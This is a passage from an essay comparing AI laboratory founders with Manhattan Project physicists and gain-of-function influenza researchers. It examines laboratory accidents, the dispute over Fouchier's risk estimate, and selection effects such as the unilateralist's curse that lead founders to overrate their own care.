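The scientists were less careful with everyday dangers. Some physicists at Los Alamos tested how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction by moving other materials around it by hand. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian went back to do one of these experiments without a colleague, which was against the safety rules. He dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly and received a dose of radiation that killed him 25 days later, at the age of 24.

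The laboratory tightened its rules, but Louis Slotin, a friend who had sat with Daghlian in hospital, kept doing a similar experiment. He held two parts of the assembly apart with a screwdriver instead of the spacers that would have stopped them from closing. According to later accounts, Fermi warned him that he would be dead within a year if he carried on. On 21 May 1946 Slotin was demonstrating the experiment to the man due to take over his work, with the same piece of plutonium that had killed Daghlian, when the screwdriver slipped. He pulled the parts apart at once, which probably saved some of the seven other people in the room, and died nine days later. After that the laboratory ended experiments by hand and made its staff work by remote control.

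Slotin must have known the danger. He had watched a friend die of it, and Fermi, whom he respected, had told him that he would be next. But he had also done the experiment many times without harm, and probably took each success as evidence of his skill when some of it was luck. Psychologists have since produced a similar illusion of control in the laboratory. Slotin's daring proves little about his colleagues, and Fermi's warning shows that some of them saw the risk clearly, but the cautious ones weren't doing the experiment.

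### Differences from the AI laboratories

The Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme, and its scientists were employees. If Rotblat had persuaded ten friends to leave with him, Groves would have replaced them and carried on. The founder of an AI company can stop its work, or at least make stopping much more likely. A founder who continues after the original reason for the work has lapsed therefore has less excuse than a physicist at Los Alamos did.

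Almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working on the bomb after their stated reason for building it was gone, even though none of them stood to get rich from it. Curiosity, habit, wartime loyalty and worry about their careers were enough to keep them there. AI founders may feel most of those pressures, and several also have billions of dollars at stake.

The Manhattan Project scientists also had a real enemy at the start. Germany had discovered fission, had a research programme and was conquering its neighbours, and the scientists knew almost nothing about its progress. Google in 2015 was a competitor, and nobody had evidence that it meant harm. AI companies can also follow each other's progress much more easily, because they sell their models to the public and outside testers compare them. On the other hand, the AI laboratories' rivals haven't collapsed as Germany did. OpenAI passed Google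 for a time, but it always had at least one serious competitor.

The dangers also differ. By 1945 the physicists were fairly sure that the bomb's owners could control it, but they worried about how it would be used. AI founders fear misuse too, but many of them also fear a system that nobody controls. The closest equivalent at Los Alamos was the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicists understood the physics well enough to calculate a margin of safety. Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. No AI laboratory can make a comparable calculation for a superhuman system, and Amodei's 10–25% estimate of catastrophe is at least 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Amodei was estimating the danger from everyone's AI and Compton was talking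 about a single test that he could have called off.

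## Gain-of-function influenza research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Most of this work is uncontroversial, but a few experiments are disputed because they make a dangerous virus more contagious or more deadly. The scientists who do them say they want to prevent a pandemic. Like the founders of the AI laboratories, they make a version of the thing they fear. But one of them also published a detailed estimate of the risk from his own laboratory, and his critics examined each factor in it.

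### The ferret studies

In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but didn't spread from person to person. Health officials feared that it might mutate and start spreading between people.

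Kawaoka gave that fear as his reason. He said in Scientific American's *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies* that H5N1 viruses were already circulating and constantly mutating, so it would be "irresponsible not to study the underlying mechanisms". Health workers who knew which changes to look for could watch for them in wild viruses. Scientific American's *Is Bird Flu Waiting to Explode?* sums up his result as "If he could do it in a lab, nature could do it, too", and traces his interest to a lethal outbreak on poultry farms in 1983.

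Nature takes the place here of the careless rival in the AI founders' argument, but creating a contagious H5N1 in a laboratory first does not prevent one from evolving naturally later. The experiment adds a second possible source of a pandemic, so it can lower the total risk only through what people learn from it.

People disagree about whether researchers have learned much from the ferret experiments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the experiments had identified. Critics reply that nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than average, and that nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) adds an ethical test from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules for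 research on people, under which scientists may risk lives only for benefits that they can't get by safer means.

A natural virus has since given Kawaoka's argument some support. In 2024 his team tested an H5N1 strain from a Texas dairy worker, and UW–Madison reported that it spread through the air between ferrets, though inefficiently, and killed every infected animal. The worker had only mild symptoms, and the strain doesn't seem to have kept spreading in the wild. So H5N1 can naturally evolve some of the airborne spread that the 2011 teams produced in the lab. But the researchers learned this by testing an existing virus, one of the safer methods the critics had in mind.

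Fouchier knew the work was dangerous. In 2011 he told one journalist that somebody had finally convinced him "to do something really, really stupid", and told another that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022) quotes both remarks. After the public outcry, he and his supporters began to play down the danger.

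### Two estimates of the risk

In December 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby roughly estimated in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that each year of this work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They used US records for "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Between 2004 and 2010, workers caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-tightest of four levels. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak, estimated from simple models at 5% to 60%.

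Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated that a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They assumed that it would infect 24% to 38% of the world, as past flu pandemics had, and that the new strain could kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The lowest of these inputs, however, multiply to about 17 million deaths, not 2 million. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

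In January 2015, Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures ignored the precautions at his laboratory. His staff handled the viruses through gloves fixed into airtight boxes, worked in pairs with the animals, and were vaccinated against H5N1. He calculated that an infection there would spread to somebody else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", and pointed out that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

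| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of laboratory infections | 0.2% per laboratory-year | Below 0.014% a year for a laboratory with ten workers |
| Airtight boxes, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | No reduction | 10 times lower |
| Vaccination | No reduction | About 3 times lower |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No reduction | 5 times lower |
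| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 5–60%, before the reductions below |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | No reduction | 100 times lower |
| Quarantine | No reduction | 100 times lower |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No reduction | 2 times lower |
| Result | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than once in 33 billion years |

The two results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The starting rates account for a factor of only about 14, and Fouchier's reductions account for the rest. The reductions for vaccines and drugs come from studies of how well each prevents flu. For containment and training, Fouchier admitted that nobody had an exact number for how well such measures work, and wrote, "I assume that it is at least a factor of 10." He also assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would give off 100 times less virus. He got the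 figure for quarantine by supposing that an exposed worker would meet one person or nobody, instead of the usual hundred or so.

Without those three round numbers, the estimate falls from 33 billion years to about 330,000. That is still a long time for one laboratory to wait for an accident, but Fouchier's confidence in his own safeguards had made the estimate about 100,000 times longer. In the arithmetic of entry from the first section, these factors all reduce r_s, the risk if the person doing the calculation does the work.

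Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had counted only infections with viruses but divided by the working time of everyone, including people who worked with bacteria. He had also treated a record of no viral infections as evidence of a rate below one in 70,000. When nothing has happened in *n* trials, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is 3/*n*, three times the limit he used. Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting those benefits counted them twice. They called the factor of 10 "arbitrary" and thought that a vaccinated, treated worker would be 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100.

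Quarantine and drugs also help only if somebody notices the exposure. If quarantine cuts the spread 100-fold when staff notice, but they miss one infection in ten, it cuts the spread only about ninefold on average, because the missed infections make up most of the remaining risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review which found that most laboratory infections had no identifiable cause, so missed exposures were a realistic possibility.

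They also cited three recent accidents at the CDC in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless. Airtight boxes and vaccinated lab staff don't protect people in another building who receive such material without knowing what it is.

Their last objection was that when an estimate is this low, the chance that the method is wrong matters more than the estimate itself. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model fails and that the critics' lower figure of 0.01% a year is right. The risk would then be at least one in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his estimate of once in 33 billion years. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had a similar problem, but they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Fouchier called his assumptions conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby considered them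 "anticonservative".

Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread badly between people. This also conflicted with the public-health case for the experiments, which depended on ferrets being a good guide to people. In an example from Lipsitch and Inglesby, only one strain in four is dangerous to humans. The risk is then three quarters lower, but officials who rely on the experiments target the wrong virus three times out of four.

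In April 2015 Fouchier conceded some of this in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He accepted that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some flu types, and that biosafety measures couldn't stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He gave no new figure. He saw no reason for the CDC accidents to affect his calculation, since they had infected nobody, and noted that Dutch and American inspectors had approved his lab's security.

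That letter answered another critic, Lynn Klotz. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, Klotz (2015) took Fouchier's own estimate of one infection per laboratory in a million years and multiplied it by 30 laboratories working for 10 years. Assuming a 10% chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, the risk for the whole field came to 3 in 100,000. If such a pandemic killed 140 million people, that would be about 4,200 expected deaths. Fouchier replied that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous safety practices, and that a 10% chance of spread did not account for those practices.

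Fouchier was right that his laboratory was better protected than an ordinary one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should give some credit for that. They gave none in their own estimate, so they probably overstated the risk in Rotterdam. But his figure of 33 billion years isn't believable for any place where people work. His error may be partly overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others, though he also had a career to protect and American and European grants for the research. His critics had reputations at stake too, but they weren't asking for permission to do anything dangerous.

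### The accident record

The record of accidents can't show which estimate was closer. Even at the higher of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, six laboratories each doing this work for ten years would have only a 6% chance of causing a pandemic, so both sides would expect none. The record is more useful for checking the individual factors in the estimates.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used data from NIH's own infectious-disease laboratories, where workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work between 1982 and 2003. That is about one infection a year for every hundred full-time workers. Fouchier estimated the yearly risk for each of his staff at one in 10 million, about 100,000 times lower. The NIH data are older and cover other microbes, but they would have to be very unrepresentative of the Rotterdam laboratory to justify a gap that large.

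The Intercept obtained more than 5,500 pages of accident reports that laboratories had sent to NIH between 2004 and 2021. The reports describe hundreds of accidents, including needle pricks, broken equipment and some infections. The Intercept's *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research* (2022) reports that a ferret in a Manhattan laboratory bit a researcher in 2011, three days after the animal had received a strain of the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people.

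Two of the accidents happened in Kawaoka's laboratory. Early in 2013 he had shown journalists around and explained his safety procedures. That November a researcher spilled a modified H5N1 virus, and a week later another pricked his finger with a needle through his glove while handling a different one. Neither strain was known to spread between mammals, and both accidents carried a low risk of infection. A biosafety officer told NIH that the laboratory's handling of the needle prick had been "an exceptional response".

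NIH disagreed. It found that the university planned to quarantine exposed researchers at home no matter how serious the exposure was, although Kawaoka had told the agency that year that he had a "designated quarantine apartment". The university later blamed a misunderstanding between him and its staff. NIH threatened to suspend or end his grant, and the university agreed to use a hospital for high-risk cases. The public heard about one accident 18 months later and about the other only in 2021.

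The university's account, *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* (Ackerman, 2023), is milder. It calls the problem a discrepancy that the university corrected and describes the letters as "straightforward". Rebecca Moritz, who worked on biosafety there at the time, thought NIH had overreacted because of the political controversy, and called Kawaoka one of the most compliant scientists she had worked with.

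Moritz may be right about him, but then even a careful scientist told his funder about a quarantine apartment that didn't exist, apparently in good faith. Fouchier ran a different laboratory, and his quarantine may have worked as he described. But quarantine was one of the two largest factors in his calculation, and the head of a laboratory can evidently be wrong about whether his quarantine exists.

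There is also reassuring evidence. Fouchier wrote that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections among laboratory workers and more than a century of flu research had produced no recorded releases. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among the laboratory staff it tested, though it tested too few people to prove much. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that laboratories often fail to report infections, and that an earlier review had singled out the Netherlands for poor reporting.

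### Who stopped and who resumed

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. Then, on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced the first pause, a 60-day halt to research to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their experiments as safe and important, but wanted time for a public debate. Kawaoka wrote in *Nature*, as quoted by *Canadian Poultry Magazine*, "Our work remains urgent – we cannot give it up."

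In March the advisory board changed its mind and backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The researchers extended their pause to about a year, ending it in early 2013, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Giving up a year's work in a competitive field was a real sacrifice, but they made it under heavy public pressure and decided for themselves when to end it.

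The US health department then introduced a framework with seven conditions for funding such work on H5N1. Epstein thinks the most important condition is that the virus could also arise naturally. Otherwise, scientists would be protecting people against a disease that would probably never exist without the research.

The government called the next halt after accidents at federal laboratories. In 2014 these laboratories discovered that they had shipped live anthrax, kept forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined Scientists for Science, a group that argued researchers could work on dangerous pathogens safely. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The halt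 affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH projects on flu and coronaviruses.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a special review for research expected to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the department's preparedness office, lists four projects that went through this review, while a 2021 *Washington Post* analysis found eight that seemed to need it. PBS Wisconsin reported that Kawaoka's laboratory was set to resume its work on H5N1, and that critics complained of secrecy in the approval. By December 2019 the laboratory was again testing how H5N1 spread between ferrets. During one of those experiments, a trainee's air hose came loose for a few seconds. The university decided that this wasn't an exposure, and NIH later called the university's response appropriate.

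Fouchier had argued in 2015 for restarting the research at any laboratory with precautions like his own. The condition is reasonable, but it would mainly restrict other laboratories, since his already met it. Researchers selected for overconfidence would be expected to support such a limit.

The US government became much stricter after the COVID-19 pandemic. A 2024 policy covered more kinds of research but, to Epstein's regret, dropped the condition that nature could produce the virus. The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House 120 days to write a replacement. Reason (2025) reported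 that the deadline passed without one, disappointing critics who had hoped for firm limits.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review system exists. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and the government says extending it to such research would need further legal action.

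Some scientists think the limits have gone too far. In the Los Angeles Times (2024), the virologist Felicia Goodrum said that without such research "we're just flying in the dark" on H5N1. Experts made similar objections to the new ban in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). They may be right that the ban will prevent scientists from learning useful things. A careless accident elsewhere and a change of president did more to stop this research than researchers' doubts about their own laboratories.

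### Differences from the AI laboratories

The flu researchers had little money to gain. Fouchier disclosed a patent on a related technique, and success brought grants and prestige, but nobody stood to make billions from the work. Greed therefore explains much less here than it might at an AI company. Fouchier was confident in his calculation without a fortune at stake, and an AI founder who has one at stake has a further reason to believe that his safeguards work.

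Virologists also can't argue, as the AI founders did, that it is safer for a careful laboratory to finish first. One flu laboratory doesn't make another safer by finishing first, and each new laboratory adds its own chance of an accident. The virologists' case for entering the field therefore depends even more on the value of what they learn.

Outsiders also had more power over the virologists than they have over the leading AI companies. American inspectors visited Fouchier's laboratory every three years, and NIH could make Kawaoka's university change its quarantine plan by threatening one grant. When the White House wanted the experiments to stop, it could refuse to fund them. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted them to stop would need a law.

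## How selection favours people who overrate their own care

Ron Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years seems biased in favour of his own laboratory, but selection can produce overconfidence even without bias. If people make honest mistakes about risk in both directions, and only those who underestimate it go ahead, then the people who go ahead will be overconfident.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI company heads aren't especially reckless, but that the head of a bold start-up will often overestimate its chances because people who do so are more likely to start one. It adds that the founders must have convinced themselves everything would be fine. Selection could produce much the same confidence without any self-deception.

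### Three curses

The effect is easiest to see in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for something that would be worth the same to any of them, though nobody knows how much. Their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate usually wins, and the highest estimate is usually too high. This problem, called the winner's curse, gets worse with more bidders, and bidders who understand it protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates.

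The optimizer's curse affects a single person choosing between several options. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who pick whichever option looks best should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are unbiased. In one of their examples, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 (about two-thirds fall within 1 of the true value). On average, the option that looks best will appear to be worth 0.85.

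Somebody worried about AI faces this kind of choice when deciding whether to campaign, study safety, join an existing laboratory or found one. If all four options are equally good and the errors are the same size as before, the one that looks best will seem about 1 unit better than it is. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that the same mechanism leads rational people with different starting beliefs to expect to outperform others. Each founder picks the approach to safety that seems most promising to him, so he will think less of the approaches others picked. Elon Musk trusted in a curious machine and Ilya Sutskever in a company with nothing to sell, and each could prefer his own plan without being vain.

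The third curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse, applies most directly to founders. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who each decide separately whether to take a step that any of them could take alone. If the step would do harm, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough to make it happen, however many others hold back. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't, and the rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. Frédéric Joliot's decision to publish his fission results in April 1939, when the physicists at Columbia were willing to keep quiet, fits the pattern too.

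If the true value of the step is V, and N people judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks it worthwhile is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that a person's error is below x. If V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is already about even.

### Twenty possible founders

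Suppose twenty people consider founding an AI laboratory. Each estimates the net benefit to the world, with an unbiased error of standard deviation 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

| True value of entering | Chance that each person enters | Average number who enter | Chance that at least one enters | Average entrant's estimate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 3.2 | 97% | +0.5 | 1.5 |
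| 0 | 50% | 10 | Almost 100% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 84% | 16.8 | Almost 100% | +1.3 | 0.3 |

When entering is harmful, seventeen of the twenty typically judge correctly and stay out, but the other three start laboratories because they sincerely believe they are doing good. This happens even though nobody in the example is greedy, reckless or biased.

When entering is worth +1, most people enter, and those who do still overrate the benefit by about 0.29 on average. The few who stay out make the serious mistake, because they think entering would do harm.

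So entrants overestimate the benefit of entering whether or not they were right to enter. Showing that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic overrated their own care therefore doesn't show that they should have stayed out. The overestimate is about five times larger when entry is harmful, but measuring it requires knowing the true benefit, which is what people disagree about.

The number of people who decline is better evidence. If three out of twenty enter, a true value of −1 is overwhelmingly more likely than +1, provided that all twenty considered the question carefully and separately. A founder who noticed that most of his well-informed peers had declined would have good reason to suspect that he was the outlier. In practice this evidence is hard to interpret, because most people who never founded an AI laboratory lacked the money, preferred other work or had never thought about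 AI catastrophe, rather than having decided against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio considered building superintelligent agents and refused, but two refusals are weak evidence.

### Founders who differ in care

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. But the founders' main argument was that a laboratory would be safer if they ran it than if somebody else did. They therefore had to judge how careful they would be, as well as whether building AI was a good idea in general.

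Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, model this kind of choice. In their simulations, people judge their own skill and then decide whether to enter a market, where only those above a certain level of skill succeed. When the judgements are unbiased but imperfect, some people enter and fail, and others who would have succeeded stay out. Outsiders see only the first mistake. Some entrants fail even when people underrate themselves on average. In one simulation, only the most skilled 16% could succeed and the average person underrated their own skill by 0.9 standard deviations, yet more than a fifth of entrants failed.

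This kind of selection does favour careful people. Suppose that people's ratings of their own care correlate at 0.5 with how careful they are, and that those who rate themselves at least one standard deviation above the mean start laboratories. On average, these founders will rate themselves about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean but will be about 0.76 above it. A founder can therefore be right that he is more careful than most people and still overestimate how far above the mean he is by a factor of two.

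Whether that error matters depends on the entry condition. In the first section's example, a founder whose laboratory would halve a 20% risk lowered the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points by entering. If the real improvement is half as large, entry lowers the risk by only 0.25 points. He was still right to enter, but with slightly more acceleration his entry would have raised the risk.

### Shared beliefs, distrust and money

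The twenty people in the example judge independently, but the founders of the AI laboratories knew one another and had heard many of the same arguments. Dario Amodei read drafts of Sam Altman's 2015 posts on machine intelligence, and Musk had invested in DeepMind before he helped found OpenAI. If half the variance in people's errors comes from a mistake they all share, the chance that anybody enters when the true value is −1 falls from 97% to about 65%. The average number of entrants is still about three, so when anybody does enter, about five do on average. Shared beliefs also make the founders' agreement weaker evidence that they were right.

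The order of entry has the opposite effect. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the outcome depends only on whether somebody acts, so once one person has acted, the others have nothing left to decide. With AI, distrust of one laboratory led people to found the next, so one person's overestimate can lead to several laboratories.

A founder who enters out of distrust can also misjudge both his own care and his rival's. If he is less careful than his rival by 1 unit, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, he will wrongly think he is the more careful one 24% of the time, compared with 16% if he knew his rival's care exactly. Amodei had an advantage here because he had worked with OpenAI's leaders for more than four years and knew them far better than Musk knew DeepMind's. But he had also quarrelled with them over power and credit, which probably made it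 harder for him to judge them fairly.

Money and ambition can lead people to enter even when they expect to do some harm. Suppose the twenty people will enter if they estimate the benefit to be at least −0.5, because the personal rewards make up for the expected harm. If the true value is −1, about six of them enter instead of three, but their average estimate is only slightly above zero. Somebody with other reasons to enter doesn't need to overrate his own care as much. This may be why Musk could found xAI while sounding unsure that it would turn out well.

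### Funders and recruits

A founder needs investors to fund a frontier laboratory and researchers to join it, and in principle both can correct the founder's mistakes. If each founder in the harmful case needed one investor's approval, and the investors judged independently and as accurately as the founders, the chance of at least one laboratory being founded would fall from 97% to 40%.

But founders can keep asking. If each can approach ten such investors and needs only one to agree, the chance goes back up to 94%. Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to meet Peter Thiel, and it didn't matter how many other rich people would have said no. Investors may also make the selection worse. Hogarth and Karelaia note that venture capitalists judge a proposal largely by its management team and look for self-confidence in the entrepreneur, among other things. An investor who takes confidence as a sign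 of ability will back the founders who most overrate themselves along with the good ones.

Anthropic also had help from people who worried about AI. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical forum post, recounts that leading figures in the AI safety community recommended that engineers apply there and that allied billionaires invested. These people understood the danger better than ordinary investors did, so their support should count as some evidence in Anthropic's favour. But they also shared many of the founders' assumptions, so they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

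Researchers are also more likely to join a laboratory if they trust it to be careful, and more likely to leave if they lose that trust, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI. Over time this removes some of the people best placed to tell a founder that he is wrong. Staff confidence in a laboratory's care is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory is careful.

### Sharing, discounting and asking permission

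Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse, and describe several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is to share information and reasoning before deciding. If the twenty possible founders averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, they would wrongly enter in the −1 case only about 4 times in a million. With the shared mistake described earlier, this rises to 8%, because averaging can't remove an error that everybody makes. People may also still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. Amodei was debating superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, and they ended up with opposite plans.

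A person who can't consult the others can discount his own estimate instead, much as a careful bidder does. He asks what the step is probably worth if he is the most optimistic person in the group, and acts only if the answer is still positive. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the lowest estimate on which anybody should act, assuming that the projects' true values and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. This threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The same calculation for twenty people gives about 1.8. If all twenty used that threshold, the chance that anybody acted would fall from 97% to 5% when the true value was −1, and would still be 99% when it was +1. This caution would rarely stop a good project, because one person is enough to start it.

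Real founders don't know how many others are considering the same step, how far their errors overlap, or what such projects are usually worth. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that corrections of this kind are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. That is a fair objection to any precise figure for AI, because there is no record of earlier superintelligence projects to learn from. But founders should still discount their estimates, since they know which way the correction should go.

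Discounting also works badly if only some people do it. Suppose eighteen of the twenty use the higher bar and two ignore it. The chance that somebody enters in the harmful case is then about a third, and the entrant is usually one of the two who made no correction. A founder could use this as an argument for entering, but it applies only if he really is one of the people who make the correction.

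The remaining remedy is to leave the decision to others, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People might obey existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. At a conference at Asilomar the following February, they agreed on guidelines for resuming it. None of the three AI laboratories waited for such an agreement.

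Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they earlier judged it harmful and stopped developing the means. Leaving them out of a vote on whether to take it tilts the result towards going ahead. A vote among the heads of today's frontier laboratories would have this fault, since it would exclude people like Bengio. It would also exclude nearly everybody who would die if the laboratories were wrong.

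### Good acts that most people opposed

A rule against acting alone might have prevented some of the best things individuals have done. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making on Vietnam. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands before the profession accepted that it saved lives. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

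Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to dissent that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so that counterweight may be less needed. They also suggest widening the group whose opinion counts, since much of the public might have voted for Ellsberg even though his colleagues would have voted against him.

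The objection is strongest where a mistake would do little damage. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands. The post acknowledges that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but says that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. That claim is hard to defend for AI, because people who said they wanted to protect humanity founded several of the leading laboratories.

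In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that society often benefits from people who overrate their ideas, because it can catch their mistakes later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since a long series of trials will follow. Most entrepreneurs will fail, but it is good that they try. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives gain-of-function research as an example of the first, and says that future AI has all three features. He concludes that innovators in such fields shouldn't rely on their own first judgement, not that they must never go ahead.

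## Experiments on the feeling of control and on overconfident entry

Selection can fill an industry with people who overestimate how careful they are, even if nobody starts out biased. If most people already overrate themselves, the entrants' errors will be larger. Psychologists have studied two well-known biases that could have this effect: the illusion of control, which is overestimating one's influence over an outcome, and overplacement, which is wrongly ranking oneself above others. The evidence for both is mixed.

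### Lottery tickets

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described selling $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers. She let 27 choose their ticket and handed tickets to the other 26. Shortly before the draw, she asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket for. The choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, according to Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. The prize was the $53 collected, so each ticket was worth about $1. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket made people feel they could beat the odds.

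In another of her experiments, people learned their three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once. She then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds. 64% of those who had learned their numbers over several days kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. A founder is involved with his laboratory every day for years, and that could feel like control over what its models will do.

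But the price somebody asks for a ticket doesn't show what they think of its chances. In *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996) gave tickets to 61 engineering students and offered an expensive chocolate truffle to anyone willing to swap. Only 25 agreed, although 49 of the 61 said that all the tickets were equally likely to win. Of the 36 who refused, five thought their ticket had a better chance and four thought it had a worse one. When the researchers handed out pens instead, over 90% of students agreed to swap. Bar-Hillel and Neter think people kept their tickets because they might regret the exchange. A founder could refuse to hand over his laboratory for the same reason, without believing he would run it more safely than his successor.

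Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test the effect of choosing. In the first seven, people who picked their own lottery numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who received them at random. The researchers then checked that their method could detect a difference. When some numbers really had better odds, choosers bet 25 cents on average and the others 20 cents. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet 18 cents.

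Participants estimated the chance that their box, out of several identical ones, held a dollar. With three boxes, those who chose their box gave it a 36% chance, and the others gave theirs 32%. Most participants gave the correct odds. The difference came from a minority who believed that some boxes were luckier and, if they could choose, took one they thought was lucky. Klusowski and colleagues compared estimates made before and after choosing and found that choosing hadn't created this belief.

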